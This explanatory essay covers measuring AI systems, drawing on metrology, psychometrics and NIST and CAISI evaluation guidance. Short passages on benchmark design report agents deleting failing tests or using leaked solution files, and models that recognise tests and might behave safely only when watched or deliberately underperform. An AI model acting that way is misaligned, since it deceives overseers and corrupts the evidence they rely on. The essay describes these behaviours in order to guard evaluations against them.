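Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value probably lies. If a shopkeeper weighs a bag of flour three times and gets 1,002, 1,004 and 1,003 grams, she could report 1,003 grams, give or take 2. But that range covers only random error. If the scale reads 10 grams heavy, the flour weighs about 993 grams, and a thousand more weighings would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, this is why a second instrument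 that works on a different principle is especially valuable.

Calibration means checking an instrument against a reference. A shopkeeper who puts a certified 1,000-gram weight on a scale and sees 1,010 can subtract 10 grams from later readings. An inspector checked the certified weight against a better one, which a national laboratory had compared with its own standard. These comparisons lead back to the definition of the kilogram, which since 2019 has been based on a constant of nature instead of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists call this unbroken chain of comparisons traceability, and each comparison adds some uncertainty.

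### The same terms applied to reasoning and safety

The first difficulty in measuring AI is defining the quantity to be measured. "Reasoning" might mean proving theorems, planning a delivery route or spotting a flaw in a contract, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. "Safety" might mean refusing to help a poisoner or never giving a nurse the wrong dose. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has many such attributes, that they overlap, and that researchers have little theoretical basis for combining them or even for ranking systems.

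Test results can fail to put models in a consistent order. Suppose models A, B and C take three tests of reasoning. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on proofs, B, C, A on planning, and C, A, B on contracts. If one model reasons better than another when it wins on most of the tests, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of numbers fits that result, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's. The representational theory of measurement, one of the theories Perrier wants to build on, formally requires the order of the numbers to match the order of the things measured. Averaging the three scores would always produce a ranking, but the ranking could change if the tester included more questions of one kind.

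The concept of uncertainty applies more easily to AI tests. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and testers can calculate how much its score varies. They also have to decide whether to measure the model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST's statistical guidance makes this distinction.

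Calibrating a test of reasoning would require a system whose reasoning was already known to measure, say, 1,000 units, and no such system exists. Safety looks easier to calibrate because harm can be recorded. A hospital, for example, can count dosing errors and check whether systems with better test scores cause fewer of them. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review, reports that few developers of safety benchmarks have tried to calibrate them. One exception is MEDFAIR, whose designers linked measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance. The review also found that 89 per cent of the benchmarks use fixed data, and that it is difficult to tell an improvement from noise without documentation of the sources of random variation.

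Traceability is the metrological requirement that AI tests meet least well. A tester can trace a benchmark score to an answer key, and the key to the people who wrote it, but the chain ends with those people's judgement. Two benchmarks that rely on different experts therefore have no common reference, however good the experts are.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) links better metrology to smaller safety margins. If tests are imprecise, anyone who sets a limit on a dangerous capability has to set it well below the level that causes concern, just as a shopkeeper with an unreliable scale has to put extra flour into every bag to be sure of not selling short.

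### Repeatable tests that are not valid

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects it. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of a claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning, based on a benchmark that measured how often it answered maths problems correctly. The model may have answered some of them correctly by remembering similar problems from its training data.

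*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses psychologists' terms for two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure covers only part of the quality it is meant to capture, perhaps the part that AI makes easier. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that quality affects the score. For instance, if graders reward fluent prose, an AI writing assistant will raise students' essay marks whether or not the students argue any better.

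Repeatability is a separate matter. For two graders, testers often express it as Cohen's kappa, one of the metrics in NIST's online catalogue of AI measurement methods, the Metrology Center. The formula corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each label a tenth of all answers as dangerous at random will agree 82 per cent of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If two real graders also label a tenth of the answers as dangerous and agree 91 per cent of the time, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.5. A kappa of 1 would mean that they agreed on every answer, but they could both be applying the same wrong rule.

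*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which an AI model grades how other AI systems work, with separate scores on nine dimensions. Scores for one dimension, Tool Execution, were consistent enough to meet the study's threshold. But the researchers concluded that they had to revise the construct because the dimension failed on condition awareness, which is roughly whether the grading takes account of the conditions under which a system worked. For example, if one system has a calculator and another does not, a grader that overlooked the difference could give both the same mark for tool use on every run, and the mark would reveal very little about how well either system uses tools. The researchers treat the finding as a priority for further checks, not as a formal verdict on validity. They noticed the ambiguity partly by reading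 the reasoning and evidence the grader had recorded, which the scores alone would not have shown.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, takes from psychology three kinds of evidence that a test is valid, which are easy to apply to a reasoning test. Content validity depends on whether the test covers planning and contracts as well as proofs. For criterion validity, models with high scores should also do better at real work that requires reasoning. Third, the scores should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests but not with scores on, say, a spelling test. Evaluators can apply these criteria only if somebody has said what the test is for. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks tells evaluators to state the intended use and the construct at the outset.

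### Whether AI abilities can have a scale

Perrier believes AI evaluation can become a measurement science with a formal theory, and likens its present state to a wild west of practices that nobody can compare. With proper scales, engineers could feed AI test results into the risk calculations they already use for other machinery. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, hold that evaluating generative AI is a social science problem. They think evaluators should learn from people who have spent more than fifty years measuring things like ideology, democracy and media bias.

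One proposal holds that AI tests measure abstract, disputed concepts and should therefore work through four levels. Its example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "demeaning". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which might list patterns such as equating a named group with an animal or a disease. The measurement instrument is the set of annotators, instructions and tallying rules that turns the definition into counts, and the measurements are the counts themselves. The main benefit of separating the levels is that people who cannot read code can still argue about the definition. Otherwise, engineers settle the meaning of the concept while they build the test, often without noticing.

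Perrier points out that other qualities once looked unmeasurable too. Philosophers often use colour as an example of a purely subjective quality, but physicists can now describe it in terms of spectra. This reply is only half convincing, because colour has a physical cause that instruments detect, whereas whether a remark demeans someone depends partly on how people take it. Reasoning probably falls in between, since a proof is correct or incorrect in every culture but people can reasonably disagree about which tasks count as reasoning.

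The next claim in dispute is that abilities have no agreed unit. Psychologists have long dealt with this by item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In its simplest version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test taker whose ability is 2 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 50 per cent chance at difficulty 2 and a 27 per cent chance at difficulty 3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability in these terms, as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. But the ability and difficulty values come from a population of test takers. For a school examination, that might be all fifteen-year-olds in a country. The population of AI models is much less clear, since one developer may release five versions of the same model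 in a year.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by rating the questions instead of comparing the test takers. Each of 18 rubrics describes how much a question demands of one ability, such as logical reasoning, on a scale that starts at 0. Testers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand rises. If a model answers 95 per cent of the questions at level 2, half of those at level 3 and a tenth of those at level 4, its ability is about 3, regardless of which other models took the test. Testers can rate a new question before any model has seen it, so the method also predicts how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. Successful predictions are good evidence that a scale measures something, and they are the most direct answer so far to people who think AI abilities cannot be measured on a scale.

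The method's weak point is its reference. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension. The chain therefore ends at one company's model applying a written rubric, and a different model might apply it differently. People can read the rubrics and check the ratings, which is more than most benchmarks allow, but the result still falls well short of traceability.

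*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explores using human populations as the reference. The aim is to state, for example, what level of logical reasoning 30 per cent of people can reach, and whether an AI system reaches it. Representative samples of people are hard to find, and even PISA and TIMSS, two large international school assessments, underrepresent the world's variety of education. According to the paper, psychologists who measure intelligence have also long struggled to put their results on a common scale. This weakens the advice to copy psychometrics, since AI evaluation lacks a common scale too.

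Wallach and colleagues can reply that social scientists manage without a unit. Because there are no agreed labels to check an abstract measurement against, social scientists collect several kinds of evidence for validity, and they do so again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and concludes that the systematic lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That goes too far, because a lack of evidence that a test is valid does not show that it is invalid. A benchmark with a vague construct can still show that a new version of a product gets fewer answers right than the old one.

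AI is easier to measure than people in one respect, because a tester can put the same question to a frozen copy of a model a thousand times, and the copy neither gets tired nor remembers earlier attempts. Perrier lists constant change as an obstacle, since repeated measurements should agree only if the thing measured has stayed the same. A frozen copy avoids this problem, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet loses the advantage because the seller may update the model overnight.

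Safety is harder to measure than reasoning, partly because more caution is not always better. A chatbot that refuses every question about drug doses never gives a wrong dose, but it is no use to a nurse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses the term propensities for traits that cause failures when there is too much or too little of them, and proposes building statistical models for them like those for abilities.

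For now the social scientists have the better practical advice, because experts can already start writing definitions, while nobody knows how to produce a unit of reasoning. A common scale could still come later, and the two camps are closer than they sound. Perrier, for example, would use ordinary metrology for hardware and something nearer to psychometrics for behaviour such as scheming.

### CAISI's open questions

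CAISI draws on both metrology and social science. Keller and colleagues call their subject metrology, but they also ask how to "systematize" the concept of AI-driven productivity, a verb they take from social scientists. Their post lists what they call an initial selection of 21 questions, under ten headings in three themes.

| Theme | Heading | What CAISI wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Construct validity | How to choose what to measure, and how to tell best or worst performance from the average |
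| Validity | Generalisation | Whether results carry over to other tasks, and whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards |
| Validity | Benchmark design | How much scores depend on the wording of prompts, and how to find test questions that also appear in the training data |
| Validity | New instruments | When a model's reasoning or internal activity is more informative than its answers, and when AI should grade AI |
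| Interpretation | Uncertainty | How to identify, calculate and report the sources of uncertainty |
| Interpretation | Baselines | How to compare AI with alternatives that do not use it, and with people who have its help |
| Interpretation | Comparison | How to compare or combine results from different evaluations |
| Interpretation | Reporting | What details readers need in order to judge a result |
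| Field measurement | Outcomes | How to measure changes that AI causes in the real world, for example in laboratory work |
| Field measurement | Stakeholders | How to involve users, subject experts and the public |

The questions about interpretation are probably the easiest to answer. Keller and colleagues complain that some published benchmark results lack error bars, and statisticians know how to add them. The field questions will take longer because researchers must follow real users for months.

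None of the 21 questions is about a unit, calibration or traceability. The closest is the question about baselines, since a comparison with expert physicians, for example, would partly serve as a reference. CAISI seems to have accepted, at least for now, that people will have to come to trust AI tests without a standard unit like the kilogram. The last heading also seems somewhat inconsistent with the removal of socio-technical methods from the expertise that NIST invites.

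### Ranking the gaps

CAISI did not rank its questions by importance. The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group is responsible for ranking the field's gaps, barriers and open questions, but its remit from NIST does not include running tests or answering the questions.

Gaps, barriers and open questions are different problems. A gap is a missing method, such as a way to test whether a chatbot gives equally good answers in forty languages. A barrier, such as a hospital's duty not to share patient records, prevents the use of a method that already exists. An open question is one that researchers do not know how to answer. Removing a barrier may require legal help or funding, and the group is well placed to notice this because some of its members have tried to use the methods.

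A ranking also needs a criterion, and NIST has not published one. If the group ranked problems by how many organisations have them, missing error bars would come near the top. If it ranked them by how much damage they could do, the failure of tests to predict how a system behaves after release might come first. The ranking would also depend on who is in the group, since a developer and a city government have different concerns.

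The group's task complements that of the Metrology Center, which catalogues existing methods. Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and NIST publishes the whole review discussion, so the catalogue is more open than the consortium's groups. But inclusion does not mean that NIST endorses a method or considers it suitable. The entry for ARC AGI, for instance, describes it as a benchmark series with a focus on reasoning, and a buyer cannot tell from this whether it is relevant to work on contracts.

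In June 2021 NIST planned a three-day workshop on AI measurement. The preparatory paper, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), describes a programme for developing metrics in established and emerging areas of AI.

### The TEVV-Athlon

On 7 August 2026 NIST published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon, a method for organisations that want to design their own tests, and took comments until 6 October. NIST published the draft under its own name, and the announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does not mention the consortium. In the method, whose name plays on "decathlon", an organisation tests a system through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages.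 NIST's draft includes its own worked example, but the one below is invented.

Imagine a city housing office that wants an AI assistant to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine.

1. Articulate and organise. The office decides what it needs to know. Gas leaks and failed heating must reach a repair crew within an hour, so the main question is how often the assistant marks an urgent request as routine.
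2. Define and construct. The office defines "urgent" in writing and makes the share of missed urgent requests one Block and the time until a crew gets the message another. It plans two Events. In one, the assistant sorts 400 old requests, 80 of them urgent. In the other, it sorts new requests for two weeks while staff sort the same ones separately. The Tools are a scoring program and a form on which staff record disagreements.
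3. Apply and measure. The assistant misses 4 of the 80 urgent requests in the old records, or 5 per cent. In the live trial it misses 9 out of 60, or 15 per cent.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. The office asks why the figures differ. Some of the gap could be chance with numbers this small. But the old records turn out to be tidy notes by telephone operators, while tenants now send photographs and misspelt messages. The office decides that a person will keep checking the routine pile.

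If the office had stopped after the first Event, it would have had a repeatable score of 5 per cent that measured how well the assistant sorts operators' notes. The office would discover this in the fourth stage, which a busy office is most likely to skip.

### Tailored tests and comparable tests

Suppose a second city tests a rival assistant in the same way and finds it misses 10 per cent of urgent requests. Each city has learned what it needed to know about its own assistant, but a third city could not use these figures to choose between the products, just as the hospital could not choose between its two sellers. The second city may count fewer things as urgent, or its tenants may write more clearly.

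Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, thinks organisations should accept the flexibility of NIST's draft evaluation framework, which he considers part of its value. He expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist. In his experience of technology risk assessments, people become good at showing that they have completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, according to which a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. ANSI's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) likewise contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". Wallach and colleagues argue that evidence of validity does not automatically carry over to a new context, which also supports a flexible framework.

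Industry also likes flexibility. When NIST was planning a general standard on testing, TechNet (2025), an association of technology company executives, praised it for helping practitioners design suitable methods "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Flexibility has a sound technical reason, and NIST itself cited rapid changes in testing methods when it decided against detailed prescriptions. But developers also have a commercial reason to prefer tests whose results can't be compared, because a seller whose customers all test differently can quote the most flattering result.

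NIST is also pursuing comparability through the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) published a road map for it in July, two weeks before the TEVV-Athlon draft. The programme tests all models on the same hidden data, with the same metrics and scoring, and NIST will publish each model's name, scores and score uncertainty on a leaderboard. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. Hiding the data prevents one of the problems behind Goodhart's law, because developers cannot train on the test questions, but they can still focus on the kinds of task that appear on the leaderboard.

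The two approaches can be combined. Organisations can give the AI Technology Evaluation a dataset and a task from their own field, and NIST will measure leading models on them. If a housing office could remove tenants' names from real repair requests, it could contribute them and get a comparison of several models on material like its own. The comparison would not show how its staff work with the assistant, so the office would still need the live trial.

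*CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for studying AI in real workplaces, offers another compromise, in which organisations run their own evaluations but share constructs and metrics. In the housing example, the cities would agree on how to define an urgent request and count misses. That would remove one reason their figures differ, but tenants in the two cities would still differ in how clearly they write. The cities could account for this by giving both assistants the same hundred requests as an extra Event, or by rating the difficulty of their own requests on a common scale, as Zhou and colleagues do for benchmark questions. Sharing the requests would take little work, but the cities would have to agree to it before testing, and the TEVV-Athlon starts from a single organisation's objectives.

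## Automated benchmarks

A program scores the answers in an automated benchmark, so no person has to judge them. Once the benchmark is built, testing another model takes little more than computing time, and most of the scores in developers' announcements come from automated benchmarks. Smith reports that CAISI considers them best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful for subjective tasks or tasks that involve people. The hospital with the dosing chatbot could use one to find out how often the chatbot gets a dose right, but not whether nurses have stopped checking its answers.

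### From question to score

In a benchmark, the nurse's question about the 18-kilogram child becomes an item, which consists of a text to send to the model, a reference answer (270 milligrams) and a scoring rule.

1. The evaluators choose the items, for example 500 questions that nurses have asked the pharmacy.
2. They write a prompt that surrounds every question with the same instructions, such as a request to put the dose on the last line.
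3. A program sends each item to the model, usually several times, because most models choose their words partly at random.
4. The program scores each answer. A simple rule that looks for "270" would mark "0.27 grams" as wrong, although the dose is right. If no rule can decide, another model may grade the answer against written criteria.
5. The evaluators combine the scores into one or more figures and report them with the settings they used.

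A model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators combine repeated tries. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40 per cent of its tries and the evaluators allow five. The average is 40 per cent. If they count the question as solved when any try succeeds (pass@5), the expected score is 92 per cent. If they require a majority of right answers, it is 32 per cent. Pass@5 may suit a mathematician who can check five proofs and needs only one good one, but the average is more relevant to a nurse who sees a single answer.

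### NIST's draft practices

On 30 January 2026 CAISI published the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, attributes the practices to CAISI's work with American developers on evaluating frontier models and to measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. It does not mention the consortium. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who run evaluations and divided it into three parts.

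The first part covers objectives and the choice of benchmark. Evaluators state what they want to measure and why, then look for a suitable benchmark and document whether it measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. The hospital's own dosing questions would be a direct measure, while a pharmacy licensing exam would be a proxy. The objective also determines which statistic to use. An average suits a buyer comparing two products, but someone assessing a serious risk may need to use the worst case, which CAISI lists as an emerging practice.

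If a benchmark is so easy that every leading model scores between 97 and 99 per cent, it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. Government testing institutes warn about this problem in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft.

The middle part covers running the evaluation, for which CAISI proposes four design principles: comparability, external validity (how closely the test resembles real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (adjusting prompts and settings until the model does its best). These principles often conflict. For example, giving two chatbots the same prompt may favour one of them, even though the comparison looks fair. The International Network recommends always scoring answers in the same way but letting prompts differ if the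 aim is to find out what each model can do.

Evaluators also have to limit how much computing an agent may use, since it could otherwise score higher than others by working longer. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language account of the draft, gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for an agent's input and output.

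Before a full run, evaluators try the code on a few items and read the logs, because a plausible score can hide a fault. An agent may have deleted a software test that it was failing, or found a file of solutions left in the test environment. A hosting company may be running a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. To catch this, the International Network suggests comparing results on a small sample with the developer's published scores.

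In the final part, on analysis and reporting, CAISI wants evaluators to give standard errors or confidence intervals, to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and to limit their claims to what they tested. For example, instead of saying that its chatbot is 94 per cent accurate, a seller could say that the chatbot, with a stated prompt and access to the hospital's tables, answered 94 per cent of 500 pharmacy questions correctly, give or take 2 percentage points. That claim would not extend to paediatric wards or to later versions of the chatbot.

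CAISI also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) shows their value. The researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests, and found that the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

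### What commenters disputed

CAISI took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The International Network was still citing the first draft in July. CAISI has meanwhile started on another kind of test, the uplift study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments on a draft about these studies until 22 February. CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines on further types of evaluation, so the new draft does not mean that it has dropped the old one.

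CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments but warned that emails could be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders therefore know mainly about the comments that their writers chose to post. If a large developer asked CAISI to soften a practice, the public would probably learn of it only from the developer or through a records request.

The published comments mostly dispute the draft's scope. CAISI concentrated on capabilities, or what a model can do. The Princeton researchers wanted reliability to have equal status, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its operator can send those tasks to a person, but the operator can't plan for failures that occur on different tasks each time.

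Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and described their findings as preliminary.

Princeton and CAISI also differ over repeated runs. Princeton's researchers want multiple runs to be a basic requirement, and say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which matters to a small testing organisation. But a tester who runs each task once cannot tell a systematic failure from an occasional one, so Princeton has the stronger case wherever a product will act without supervision.

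The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups raised a different objection after applying the draft to a test of several language models that recommended homes to buyers. The test looked for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody planned to look for it.

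The groups asked NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing and lending. NIST cannot impose requirements through a voluntary guide, but it could easily add discriminatory output to the worst-case behaviours that evaluators should consider, as the groups also proposed. The political obstacle is probably larger than the technical one, since NIST has removed fairness from the expertise it asks consortium members to bring.

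*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a lesser-known group called the Box Commons, points out that evaluation results increasingly affect certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address readers without technical training. An insurer, for instance, might set a premium from a single percentage without seeing the evaluators' caveats.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

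In February 2026 NIST published a companion report on the statistics of benchmark scores, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark's designers could have included.

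The same accuracy estimate can have very different uncertainty. Suppose a model tries each of 100 questions 10 times and gets 50 per cent of the 1,000 answers right. It might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, or it might solve every question about half the time.

If a model always solves the same 50 questions in a set of 100, more tries will not change its score, so the standard error (the typical size of the error caused by chance alone) is 0 for this set. But another 100 questions might easily have included 45 or 56 that the model could solve, so the standard error for the wider set of questions is about 5 points. If the model instead solves every question half the time, only the luck of each try matters, and the standard error is about 1.6 points for both this set and the wider one.

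The calculation needs two numbers. W is the variation within questions, which is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a question. B is the variation between questions, which is the variance of those success rates. For n questions and m tries each,

standard error for this set = √(W ÷ (n × m))

standard error for the wider set = √((B + W ÷ m) ÷ n)

With an overall score of 50 per cent, B and W always add up to 0.25. The table includes an intermediate case.

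| How the model reaches 50 per cent | B | W | Standard error, this set | Standard error, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the questions, never the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Solves half the questions 82 per cent of the time, the rest 18 per cent | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Solves every question half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

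With a single try per question, an evaluator could not tell these cases apart, because both would produce about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 5 points. Repeated tries show which case applies. More tries help if the model solves every question half the time, but if it always solves the same half, the evaluator needs more questions. Reducing the wider standard error from 5 points to 1.6 would then take about 1,000 questions, however many times the model tried each one. This partly answers the dispute over repeated runs, because an evaluator can run a small sample of questions several times and then decide whether further repetition is worth the cost.

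The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Suppose one model always solves 50 of the 100 questions and another always solves 58. The second is certainly better on this set. If the two models' successes overlap only by chance, the standard error of the 8-point gap on the wider set is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be luck. If the second model solves the same 50 questions and eight more, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, and the advantage is probably real. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, some pairs of models in its data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

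### What a generalised linear mixed model adds

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) estimates the chance of each right answer from a model's ability and a question's difficulty, much as item response theory does. "Mixed" means that it combines fixed quantities, such as a particular model's ability, with random ones, here the question difficulties. The statistician assumes that these difficulties are drawn from a common distribution, typically a bell curve, whose spread describes how much difficulty varies among questions of this kind, including those nobody has written yet.

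NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three well-known benchmarks. When the statistical assumptions fit the data, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

The difficulty estimates also gave information that a total score leaves out. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the models. A question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. Either different questions are hard for models than for people, or the writers' labels are inaccurate. A question with a very unexpected difficulty may also have a wrong answer key, so evaluators can use the estimates to decide which questions to check first.

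Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why the split between B and W is useful. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both tasks, one of which asks questions about small tables of data and the other whether a logical argument is valid. On the table task, the models tended to get the same result each time they repeated a question, but results varied more from question to question. On the logic task, they were less consistent when they repeated the same question. The average scores alone would not show a buyer this difference.

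The method's assumptions can also be wrong. A bell curve fits badly when a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, because the difficulties form two separate clumps. NIST says that GLMMs provide some ways to check assumptions, and ordinary averages remain a reasonable alternative. A more basic problem with every method is that benchmark designers cannot draw questions at random, because no complete list of possible questions exists. The results therefore generalize only to questions the same designers would have written in the same way, and no formula can extend them to a setting such as a hospital ward.

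### Questions that leaked into training data

Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well on the test by remembering the answers, while its accuracy on the wider set of questions stays the same. Suppose a model would solve half of 100 questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 40. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 60, and scores 70 per cent. Since it gives the memorised answers every time, the standard error shrinks, which makes the inflated score look more precise.

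Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), from a company that hosts AI models and datasets, cites analyses in which about 3 per cent of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources, and links this leakage to a 15 per cent drop in performance. Questions that make up 3 per cent of a benchmark can add at most 3 points to the total, so the 15 per cent probably refers to the leaked questions alone. In that case the effect on the total would be about half a point, which is too small to matter for most purposes, but a benchmark that has been public for years could be affected much more.

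One precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that designers put in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. DCOD reports that the NIST draft covers this technique. The technique fails if somebody copies the questions to a website without the string, or if the developer does not search for it.

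Evaluators can also keep the questions private. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's head of policy stressing that the data had to be held out so that no model had seen it. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got about half the questions right on average, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Private questions protect against leakage only if people trust whoever keeps them, and Scale also sells training data to AI developers.

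### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, such as a neatly formatted multiple-choice question or an implausible story. Unlike leakage, this can happen with questions the model has never seen. Adding more questions does not help, since all of them may look like tests. A statistical model can estimate performance on a wider set of test questions, but a hospital cares about how its chatbot answers real ones.

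In 2025, researchers from the MATS research programme and the testing organisation Apollo Research measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may well have closed the gap with people.

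A model that recognises a test does not necessarily perform differently. In a chemistry exam, it still has to know the chemistry, and could only lower its score by deliberately underperforming. The risk is greater in tests of safe behaviour, where a model might be careful only when it thinks someone is checking. The International Network asks evaluators to report whenever a model mentions that it may be in a test. It also warns that a model may notice without saying so, and considers this unspoken awareness an open research problem. Hospitals could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by building test items from real queries with the patients' details removed.

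### Scoring by another model

A program can check a dose or run code, but it cannot easily decide whether a summary of a patient's notes is adequate, because there are many acceptable ways to write one. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model as a judge, with a rubric that describes good and bad answers. The difficulty is that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system the evaluators are testing.

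Language models used as judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In 2023, researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The researchers also padded answers by repeating points in different words. This fooled GPT-4 in about 9 per cent of cases, but two other models in about 91 per cent. These models are now old, but the test is still useful for any new judge, because average agreement can hide a weakness that a developer could exploit.

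People can correct an automated judge's score by checking some of its work. Suppose a judge accepts 70 per cent of 2,000 summaries, each of a different patient's notes. Pharmacists then read 200 of them, chosen at random. In that sample the judge accepted 140 and the pharmacists accepted 124, because the judge wrongly accepted 20 summaries and wrongly rejected 4. Its acceptance rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected score is 62 per cent. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives a standard error of about 2.6 points here, compared with 3.4 from the pharmacists' 200 reviews alone. The judge saves work even though it is biased, provided that the pharmacists' sample is random.

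NFHA manually checked the raw data from its housing test and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. It also worried that a company might retire the judge model, which would break the evaluation and make it impossible to compare later scores with earlier ones. An evaluator who keeps full logs can have a new judge grade the old answers again.

### Prompts and tools

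Benchmark accuracy depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model, so a score is hard to interpret without those details. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points when they changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators. That was an extreme result for one small model, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much steadier. But researchers at Princeton University found that agents that coped well with technical faults could still fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

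A model might score 44, 50, 51 and 55 per cent with four reasonable wordings of the same prompt. An evaluator who reports only the 55 has picked the luckiest result. To avoid this, the International Network advises evaluators to split the questions, adjust the prompt on one part and report results only from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

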